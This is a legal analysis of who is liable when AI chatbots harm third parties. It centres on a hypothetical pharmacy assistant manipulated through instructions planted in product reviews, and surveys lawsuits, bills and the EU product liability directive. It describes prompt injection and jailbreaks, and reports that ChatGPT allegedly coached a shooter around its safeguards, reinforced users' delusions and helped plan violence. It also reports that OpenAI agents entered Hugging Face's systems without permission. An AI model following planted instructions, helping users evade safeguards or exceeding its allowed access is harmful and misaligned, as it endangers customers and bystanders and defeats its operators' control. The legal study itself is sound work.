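The UK taskforce applies the general approach to AI by comparing AI to a knife. As Freshfields explain, a knife manufacturer presumably knows that some customers will misuse its products, but it is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable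 for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or that person could and should have prevented the misuse but did not. Freshfields take "obviously dangerous" to mean that the AI lacked suitable safeguards. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances must be for liability to arise.

The comparison suits the model provider better than the pharmacy. A language model has many uses, as a knife does, and the provider knows little about any particular shop. The pharmacy's assistant has a narrow purpose and, unlike a knife that has been sold, remains under the pharmacy's control. The second exception could therefore apply to many careless deployers. To apply it, though, a court still has to decide whether a business "should have" prevented the misuse, which is much the same as asking whether it was negligent.

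The taskforce has a different rule for harm that AI causes by acting autonomously. It thinks the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Variant B could fall under either rule, because the attacker misused the assistant by planting the text, but nobody was directing the assistant when it chose the review and wrote the answer. The shopper would argue that the assistant acted autonomously, and the pharmacy would argue that the attacker misused it. It is unclear from the published summaries which rule applies when an attack causes the autonomous act.

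### The two injury variants compared

The flatmate in variant A has a weak case under either system. The attacker acted deliberately both when he extracted the dose and when he forwarded it. An American court would ask whether such a deception was one of the risks that made the pharmacy's conduct careless. The pharmacy's safeguards exist mainly to stop customers from believing bad advice, and the attacker didn't believe it. The flatmate would need evidence that businesses should also expect people to extract false answers to fool others. People have shared screenshots of chatbots' bad answers for years, so he might persuade a jury. In England, the claim would very probably fail because the pharmacy had no control over the attacker or his messages.

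The shopper in variant B should be able to overcome the intervening-act argument in the United States. Under section 449, if the pharmacy was careless because it left its assistant open to planted instructions, it cannot use a planted instruction as an excuse.

An English court could well reach the same result, but the pharmacy would have more grounds to contest it. A 20% yearly chance of injury may be high enough to require an affordable safeguard, but it is not "very likely" in Lord Reid's sense. The shopper would answer that his remark concerned officers who failed to restrain other people, whereas the pharmacy's own assistant gave her the dose. *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018) would help her. Police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a busy street, and in the struggle the men fell on an elderly passer-by. The Supreme Court held the police liable because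 the officers had created the danger themselves by making the arrest so close to her.

Timing could also help her, because an intervening act has to come after the defendant's careless act. If the attacker planted his review on Monday and the pharmacy connected its assistant to the reviews on Tuesday, the attacker did nothing afterward that could break the chain of causation.

### Suits over violence by chatbot users

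Many people are now suing over what a chatbot told someone else. Nearly all of these suits concern consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, where the same company trains the model and offers the chatbot to the public, so they cannot show how a court would divide responsibility between a model provider and a pharmacy. In most of them, the chatbot allegedly helped or encouraged a user without being tricked. The suits are relevant mainly to the argument that the user's crime relieves the company of liability.

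#### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Madison Askins, one of the wounded, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court. In her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 14 July, she alleges that the student Phoenix Ikner discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT, uploaded photographs of his guns, and learned from it how to use them and when the student union was busiest. The court has not tested these allegations, and Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder, according to PBS.

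Askins alleges that ChatGPT failed to refuse, to restrict the account or to alert anyone. She does not describe a jailbreak. Her seven claims include negligent design, design defect, aiding and abetting, and negligent entrustment, the tort of giving something to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. She frames these claims so that the gunman's crime is the very risk OpenAI should have guarded against, as a plaintiff would when trying to bring a case within section 449.

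Askins's case on factual cause looks harder. She alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, but on her own account he already had the guns, and a student could easily find out when the union was crowded. Fortune (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" with information available from public sources. Her allegation that OpenAI should have alerted the police may be stronger, though she would have to prove that the police would have stopped him.

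In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, had sued in May, and Reese Gourley, a survivor, had sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In October, Joshi disputed OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). As of early December, no ruling was known on whether the gunman's crime relieves OpenAI of liability.

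#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI is being sued over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, about which it allegedly had a warning. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then herself. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, recounts press reports that OpenAI had considered months earlier telling the police about her conversations with its chatbot. It deactivated her account instead, and she opened another. Families of victims filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September.

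These cases come closest to the manipulation of a chatbot. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards and obtain information about violent scenarios. If that is right, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the circumvention was her independent act. She also got around a restriction by opening a second account, but that was easy to foresee. No court has made findings about either.

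If OpenAI identified her as a possible danger, the plaintiffs have a much stronger argument on foreseeability than someone who can only point to general warnings. They must still show that OpenAI had a duty. A company can close the account of a user it knows may be violent, but that doesn't mean the law requires it to call the police in another country. The comparison with the pharmacy is imperfect because the pharmacy may know nothing about its attacker except what he typed on its website.

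OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In November it argued that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also asked the judge, unsuccessfully, to keep the chat records sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that a California judge ordered the shooter's communications with ChatGPT made public. The records could show whether the shooter manipulated the chatbot at all, but the order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

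#### The alleged stalker

A court has acted to protect a non-user in one case. An anonymous woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she alleges that the chatbot generated false clinical reports portraying her as dangerous, which the man sent to her family, friends and colleagues, and that it encouraged him to threaten her.

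On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give his chat logs to the woman's lawyers. Kahn made this temporary order at an emergency hearing and did not find that OpenAI had done anything wrong. OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day it says it first learned of the situation.

The woman says that an automated system flagged and deactivated the man's account in August 2025, and that an employee reviewed it and reinstated it the next day. She does not claim that he got past a safeguard. She also says that she sent the company a notice of abuse and that it took no action. Under the UK taskforce's approach, these facts would support the exception for a company that could and should have prevented the misuse. A pharmacy would be in a similar position if a customer reported a planted review and an employee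 marked the report as a mistake.

#### The Adams killing and the North Carolina plot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in California that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune (2025)). The estate alleges that the chatbot agreed too readily with a delusional man, not that he tricked it into doing so.

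A separate federal suit concerns Soelberg's own death. OpenAI asked the court only to stand aside because of the state case over Adams's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026). He did not rule on whether ChatGPT caused either death. The estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, list the order of 13 April 2026 under the heading "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which could wrongly suggest that he approved the claim.

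A November 2026 suit alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a North Carolina woman that her husband was abusive and then drew up a "personalized plan" to help her murder him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of putting user engagement before safety. As reported, the complaint is about weak safeguards, with no suggestion that she had to defeat them.

The taskforce expects a calculating attacker's act to break the chain of causation because he makes an independent decision. If a chatbot helped to create the delusion that led a user to violence, his decision was less independent, and a court has less reason to treat his act as an intervening cause. The pharmacy's attacker knew exactly what he was doing, so a victory for the Adams estate would not necessarily help the pharmacy's shopper.

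Most of the California state cases are at an early stage. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that the litigation could last for years. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a further group of cases, filed by eight state attorneys general against OpenAI on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent. That allegation could matter in a manipulation case, because the easier a restriction is to defeat, the more foreseeable it is that someone will defeat it.

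#### A purely financial claim

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) is suing OpenAI in Illinois over legal help that ChatGPT gave a woman in a disability benefits dispute. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), the insurer alleges that faulty advice led her to breach a settlement and file a flurry of motions. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence. None of these is a negligence claim, so the insurer may avoid negligence law's usual limits on recovering purely financial loss.

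OpenAI replied in May that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. This is the intervening-act argument, but the woman allegedly asked for legal help and received it without a jailbreak. A business whose chatbot readily provides a service can't easily claim that a customer misused the chatbot by accepting that service.

### False statements that a user provoked

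A chatbot can also harm a person's reputation. Suppose the attacker gets the pharmacy's assistant to state that a named local doctor has lost her licence. To succeed in a defamation claim, the doctor would generally have to prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement about her to someone else. American law also requires some degree of fault.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) is the best-known American ruling on a chatbot's defamatory output. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT's first output was that it could not open the link, but when he tried again, it produced a summary in which a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

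A Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and the chatbot's message that it could not open the link. It also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was even negligent, since a chatbot's mistake does not prove that its maker was careless, and that he had suffered no loss, because the only person who read the story did not believe it.

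Riehl persisted after a warning, much like the worried parent who rewords a question, but he did not jailbreak the chatbot. The court treated what he knew as important. An attacker who has forced an assistant to make a false statement knows even better than Riehl did not to believe it. If the attacker is the only person who reads the statement, the doctor in the example has almost no claim against the pharmacy.

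Google has made provocation part of its defence. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued it in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that its AI models had falsely linked him to sexual assault and other misconduct. In its motion to dismiss, Google blamed people who had misused developer tools to make the models hallucinate. It added that Starbuck had not identified anyone who was misled. He would presumably answer that asking a model about a named person is an ordinary use, even through a developer tool. On Google's account, the case is closer to provocation than *Walters* is, but the users did not necessarily defeat a safeguard.

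If a claimant provokes the statement himself, American law gives the company a further defence. Under section 583 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a person who consents to a publication cannot sue over it. Someone who asks a chatbot about himself to find out what it tells other people has not clearly consented to a false answer. But if he keeps rewording the question until the chatbot accuses him of a crime, the company has a much better argument that he consented. The defence would not apply to the doctor, because the attacker provoked the statement without her knowledge.

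The harm usually begins when the attacker posts the statement elsewhere, and he is then publishing it himself. Section 576 of the same Restatement can make the original publisher liable for a repetition it should reasonably have expected, so the doctor could argue that the post was foreseeable because users often share screenshots. Her claim would resemble the flatmate's and face the same difficulty, because the attacker deliberately passed on something he knew to be false.

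In England she would also have to show that the pharmacy published the statement. According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks liability could arise if a human reviewed the output, or if a business deployed the AI to publish statements publicly. A private reply to the attacker fits neither description well. Mishcon de Reya add that the taskforce's final statement discusses an approach based on whether the defendant participated in or authorised the publication. The pharmacy authorised its assistant to talk about medicines, but would deny that this covered accusations against doctors.

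### Images of real people

The suits over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, involve images that appeared in public. In late 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of real women and asked Grok to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok often posted the altered picture under the original. In January 2026, the writer Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her, and an anonymous woman filed a proposed class action in California.

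Users generally did not need to defeat a safeguard, because Grok carried out plain requests. xAI restricted the feature in January, after the images had caused an international outcry. The users acted deliberately, but it would be hard for xAI to call this unforeseeable misuse when its product accepted the requests and published the results. Under section 449, a plaintiff would argue that such requests were the reason for having a safeguard.

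These allegations would be relevant to the pharmacy if its assistant answered customers' questions publicly on its product pages. An attacker who planted a false accusation against the doctor would then not need to forward it, because the pharmacy's own website would show it to every visitor. The doctor could argue that the pharmacy had published the accusation to people who had no reason to disbelieve it, and her position would be much closer to the shopper's in variant B than to the flatmate's.

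## The model provider's liability to strangers

The shopper in variant B has never dealt with the company that trained the pharmacy's language model, so she can recover damages from that company only in tort, by proving either that it was careless or that it supplied a defective product.

A nineteenth-century court would probably have dismissed either claim. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), English judges refused to let an injured mail-coach driver sue the man responsible for keeping the coach in repair, because that man's contract was with the Postmaster General. New York's highest court allowed a similar claim in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), after a car wheel with defective spokes collapsed. The injured driver had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. Judge Cardozo held that Buick owed the driver a duty of care because it knew that someone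 other than the dealer would use the car and that a carelessly made car would endanger him. Other American courts followed, and *Donoghue v Stevenson* later established a similar rule in England.

### Negligence

Like Buick, a model provider knows that its customers will make its product available to other people, and that some of those people will try to manipulate the model. What reasonable care requires of the provider is harder to say, because the pharmacy decided to let the assistant read reviews and answer questions about doses. A provider can train its model to resist planted instructions, test it against known attacks and tell customers which attacks still succeed, but it cannot inspect every business that uses the model.

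American law often allows a supplier to rely on a knowledgeable business customer to act on a warning. If the provider clearly warned the pharmacy that the model may follow instructions hidden in reviews, a court could well find that the provider had done enough, since only the pharmacy could disconnect the reviews from the model. A provider that advertised its model as safe for reading untrusted text would have a much weaker defence.

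The best-known American ruling on a chatbot developer's duty is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so the court had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true.

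The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with the boy and so owed him no duty. The court found a duty on a broader ground. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous when they released it to the public.

The shopper could use the same rule, because it protects "others", not just customers. She would have more trouble proving control, because Character Technologies ran both the model and the app, whereas the pharmacy's provider controls only the model. A court might find that the provider controlled how readily the model followed strangers' instructions, but not whether a stranger's text reached it.

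### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding developers liable, whereas most legal scholars have preferred strict liability or another special regime. He points out that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

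He also thinks negligence suits language models better than the alternatives, because they do so many things and can cause harm in so many ways. Product liability normally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover harm from a model that the developer uses only internally or that someone steals, and it often would not cover harm from a model that the developer gives away. Negligence can cover all three cases.

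Another of his reasons is that the provider does not collect all the benefits of its model. A model that can discuss medicines may help many parents with sick children, but its provider earns only a licence fee. If the provider had to pay for every injury caused by misuse, however careful it had been, it might disable the feature even though the public would be worse off. Under negligence law, a court can count the benefit to the parents when it decides whether the provider acted reasonably.

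Ramakrishnan sees a serious gap where the victim has suffered only financial or emotional harm. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, the developer usually owes no duty in negligence to protect strangers from financial loss, and the agent cannot legally commit fraud because it is not a person. He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This duty would help a shopper if planted text made the pharmacy's assistant trick her into paying a fraudster's account. It would help the voucher's buyer in variant C less, because the attacker, not the assistant, sold him the voucher.

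He also wants courts to let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when the model has plainly malfunctioned. Product liability law already has a similar rule, but under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products liability, the claimant must show that the harm did not result solely from other causes. After an attack, the provider will say the planted review was the other cause, so the shopper would still need an expert to explain why a better model would have ignored it.

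Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan thinks liability could discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models. If a provider tests its model and finds that it obeys 3% of planted instructions, the shopper's lawyer can use the report to prove that the provider knew about the weakness. The lawyer would have no such report if the provider had never run the test. This especially worries him because society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers. He thinks no change in liability rules would fully solve the problem, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

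Negligence law gives providers some reason to test, because skipping a test that any reasonable provider would run is itself careless. But the shopper would have to prove what the missing test would have revealed, which is much harder than quoting a test report. A provider that thinks only about lawsuits would therefore still have some reason not to test.

### Whether a model is a product

To use strict product liability, the shopper would first have to prove that the provider supplied a product. Florida's courts follow section 402A of the *Restatement (Second)*, whose examples are physical things such as cars, water heaters and chairs. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that Character.AI was a service.

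The *Garcia* court treated the app as a product for some purposes. Earlier decisions had distinguished the ideas in a book or video game, which are not products, from the object that carries them. In a car-crash case, a Florida trial court had applied this distinction to the Lyft app, which had allegedly distracted the driver. The *Garcia* court also applied it, allowing the mother to bring product claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its imitation of human mannerisms, but not over the ideas or expressions in the chats.

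An unsafe dose looks more like an idea than a design feature. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the book's contents were not a product, but it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It also suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product. The shopper should therefore base her claim on the model's inability to distinguish a stranger's instructions from the pharmacy's, and treat the false dose as the result. The distinction between ideas and design is rather artificial for a chatbot, since the design affects every sentence it writes, but under *Garcia* her claim depends on it.

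*Garcia* is a weak precedent because it is a preliminary ruling by one trial court. The case never reached trial, and Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. Ramakrishnan adds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

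California courts may eventually decide whether ChatGPT is a defective product. On 3 February 2026, the California Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought a group of suits against OpenAI before a single court. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs in the twelve suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts. No ruling on the defect question was known by early December.

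A related California case shows why plaintiffs usually plead negligence as well. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media, so the plaintiffs won on negligence.

### Design defects and foreseeable misuse

Under the consumer-expectations test, one of the two main tests American states use for design defects, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

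California allows the consumer-expectations test only when people know from ordinary experience how safe a product should be. Hardly anyone expects a pharmacy's chatbot to repeat a dangerous dose from a stranger's review, but most people have no particular expectation about the model underneath it. The test may therefore work better against the pharmacy than against the model provider. It should not matter much that the shopper is a stranger to the provider. Florida's Supreme Court, for instance, extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

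The other test compares the product with a safer alternative. Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its omission made the product not reasonably safe. Suppose the provider's model obeys 10 of every 100 planted instructions, and a different training method would have cut this to 2. That method would have stopped 80% of the successful attacks, so the shopper could probably show that the safer model would have protected her. If the alternative cost little, she would have a strong case. But if it also made the model refuse a third of honest questions about medicine, the provider could argue that it would have made the product much less useful.

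The shopper might point to the two models that resisted every jailbreak in *AI Security Leaderboard*, but she would need evidence about resistance to planted text. She would also have to show that the safer design was feasible when the provider supplied its model. This is easier in California because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she proves that the design caused her injury, the provider must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

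Manufacturers must also design for foreseeable misuse, which can include crime. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. A federal court in New York ruled for the manufacturer because the packaging had three features that made tampering difficult, and the manufacturer did not have to make it impossible. A model provider could rely on this ruling if it had built in good protection against planted instructions. The analogy is limited because a manipulated answer looks just like an ordinary one, with no broken seal to alert the customer.

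### Models as components

Even if a language model counts as a product, the pharmacy's customers use it only as a component of the pharmacy's assistant. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products liability, the supplier of a component is liable for harm that the finished product causes if the component was itself defective and that defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

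The rule protects companies that sell sound, general-purpose parts. DuPont sold Teflon to a company that used it in jaw implants, and the implants broke down inside patients. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that DuPont was not liable, because Teflon was safe for many uses and the implant's manufacturer had chosen to use it in implants. Without the rule, suppliers of basic materials would have to become experts in their customers' businesses.

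The *Garcia* court applied section 5 to Google. The mother alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of the app, and had supplied cloud computing without which the app could not have run. The court held that this could amount to substantial participation, unlike an earlier case in which a supplier had only worked with the carmaker Saturn on designing the seats for its cars. Google would not have substantially participated merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to a model that Google had already described publicly.

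Most model providers will have done much less for a pharmacy than Google allegedly did for Character Technologies. If the provider only sold access to a standard model and the pharmacy connected the reviews itself, the provider did not substantially participate. It could have done so if its engineers built the connection or trained the model specifically to answer questions about medicines.

The shopper would otherwise have to prove that the model itself was defective. The provider would compare the model to Teflon, arguing that even a model that sometimes obeys planted text is safe enough for many tasks, such as suggesting gift ideas. The shopper would reply that reading other people's text is one of the main reasons businesses buy language models, so a model that does this badly is defective for an ordinary use. Her reply would be much stronger if rival models resisted the same attack.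 If every model on the market failed to resist it, a court would be more likely to blame the pharmacy for using one to advise on doses.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American internet companies a further defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a shopper read and believed the planted review on the pharmacy's website, they could not sue the pharmacy for publishing it.

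The defence is weaker for an assistant's answer, because the statute does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley concluded that whether the defence applies depends closely on how a system works, and that AI should not have blanket immunity. They also urged courts to consider which designs a ruling would reward. For example, a rule that protected only word-for-word quotation would give companies a reason to build assistants that copy.

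Section 230 should not apply if the assistant invented the dose, because nobody else provided it. Variant B is less clear because the attacker supplied the figure. An assistant that replied, "One reviewer recommends twice the usual dose", would come close to republishing the review. If it instead presented the figure as its own advice, it removed the warning that a stranger was the source. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity to a website that had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The shopper could argue that removing the warning was such a contribution.

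The injured third party could avoid Section 230 by suing over the model's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a feature that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

Section 230 immunity seems a poor fit for text that a model composes, but no appeals court is known to have decided whether it applies. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 for chatbots. If this refers to *Garcia*, it is an overstatement, because the defendants in that case relied on free speech and the court did not rule on Section 230.

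### Free speech

The First Amendment limits tort claims over speech, including claims between private parties. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the Amendment barred the whole case because the app's users had a right to receive its output. The court let them assert their users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

The defendants had compared their chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected because they communicate ideas. The court thought the defendants had not shown why the words a language model strings together do the same. It drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion about software that moderates social media. Barrett thought that a program that carries out its owner's decision to exclude certain views might express that decision, but she doubted that the same was true if the owner leaves the judgement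 to an AI tool.

Another court could easily disagree, and OpenAI has since raised free speech as a defense in the suits over shootings. But a finding that the output is speech would not end the case, because American law allows some claims over speech, such as defamation. In July 2026, a judge refused to end Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). The ruling requires Google to defend the case but does not establish that it is liable.

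False statements in advertising and sales get no First Amendment protection, which could weaken the pharmacy's defense if its assistant misstates the dose of a medicine it is trying to sell. The provider has a better free-speech argument because it is not selling the medicine. The shopper would again do best to argue that she objects to how the provider built the model, not to anyone's opinions.

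### Bills before American legislatures

Three proposals would change these rules in the United States. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would remove the first obstacle to the shopper's product claim, though she would still have to prove a defect. There was no known vote on the bill as of early December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

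The second proposal is Hawley's bill on AI agents that break into computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered without permission the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the bill as upcoming the next morning, but later that day Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced it.

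The bill would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. It would not obviously help someone who received a false dose, but it could matter if an attacker manipulated the pharmacy's assistant into breaking into a supplier's computers, since the supplier would then be the third party. This bill also lapses in January unless Congress passes it.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the third proposal on 8 September 2026. He had already brought what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI. He wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings. This could cover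 both the provider and the pharmacy, because each controls some of these.

Under Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's proposed criminal penalties for AI companies, courts could order a convicted company to compensate victims, so an injured outsider might recover money without bringing a civil suit. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reports that Uthmeier also wants to explore liability for chatbots that give medical advice. The proposal is hard to judge in more detail because his office did not release the full text with the announcement (The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026)). He plans to seek legislation in the session that begins in March 2027.

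### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, while American courts are still debating the question. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A company that substantially modifies an older system after that date can bring it under the new rules.

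A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by the same date. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill to implement it in December 2025. If a country is late, a claimant there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but that country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

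#### Who is liable, and for which losses

The claimant can sue the manufacturer, which includes a company that develops a product or has someone else develop it and markets it under its own name. The pharmacy could therefore be the manufacturer of its assistant. The model provider could be liable as the maker of a component, because the directive counts intangible items as components. The model must have been defective and made the assistant defective. As under the American rule, the component's maker is not liable if the finished product's design caused the defect. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

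Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the voucher's buyer has no claim. The shopper in variant B could claim for her injury and the wages she lost because of it.

#### Proving the defect

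A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive eases this burden in several ways.

If the injured person presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused her injury during reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The provider can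 rebut each presumption.

These rules would help the shopper a good deal, because she asked an ordinary question, received a dangerous answer, and cannot examine the model. The provider's best defense would be that its model worked as well as any model can and that the pharmacy exposed it to the attack.

#### The attacker's part

Under article 13, a third party's act that contributes to the damage does not reduce a company's liability. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the directive, gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the vulnerability makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. This removes most of the intervening-act argument that the pharmacy and the provider could make in an English negligence case.

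The shopper must still prove that the vulnerability was a defect. The directive does not treat every successful attack as proof of one, and people may not be entitled to expect a model that resists all manipulation. But the provider cannot avoid liability merely because nobody knows how to fix prompt injection. The directive's defence for unknown risks applies only if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and this weakness has been publicly known for years.

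Product liability is also harder to establish because the harm came from words. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this approach, since its recitals state that information is not a product.

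A provider will probably compare the unsafe dose to the horseradish recipe in *Krone*. The better view is that the two differ, because the newspaper only carried a columnist's mistake, while the assistant's software produced the false answer. If the two were treated alike, the directive would hardly ever apply to a chatbot, even though it names AI systems as products. Variant A is closer to *Krone*, since the flatmate received only false information in a message from the attacker.

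### English law

The new directive does not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive. The UK taskforce doubts that software alone counts as "goods" under the Act, so strict liability applies to AI mainly when it is part of a physical product.

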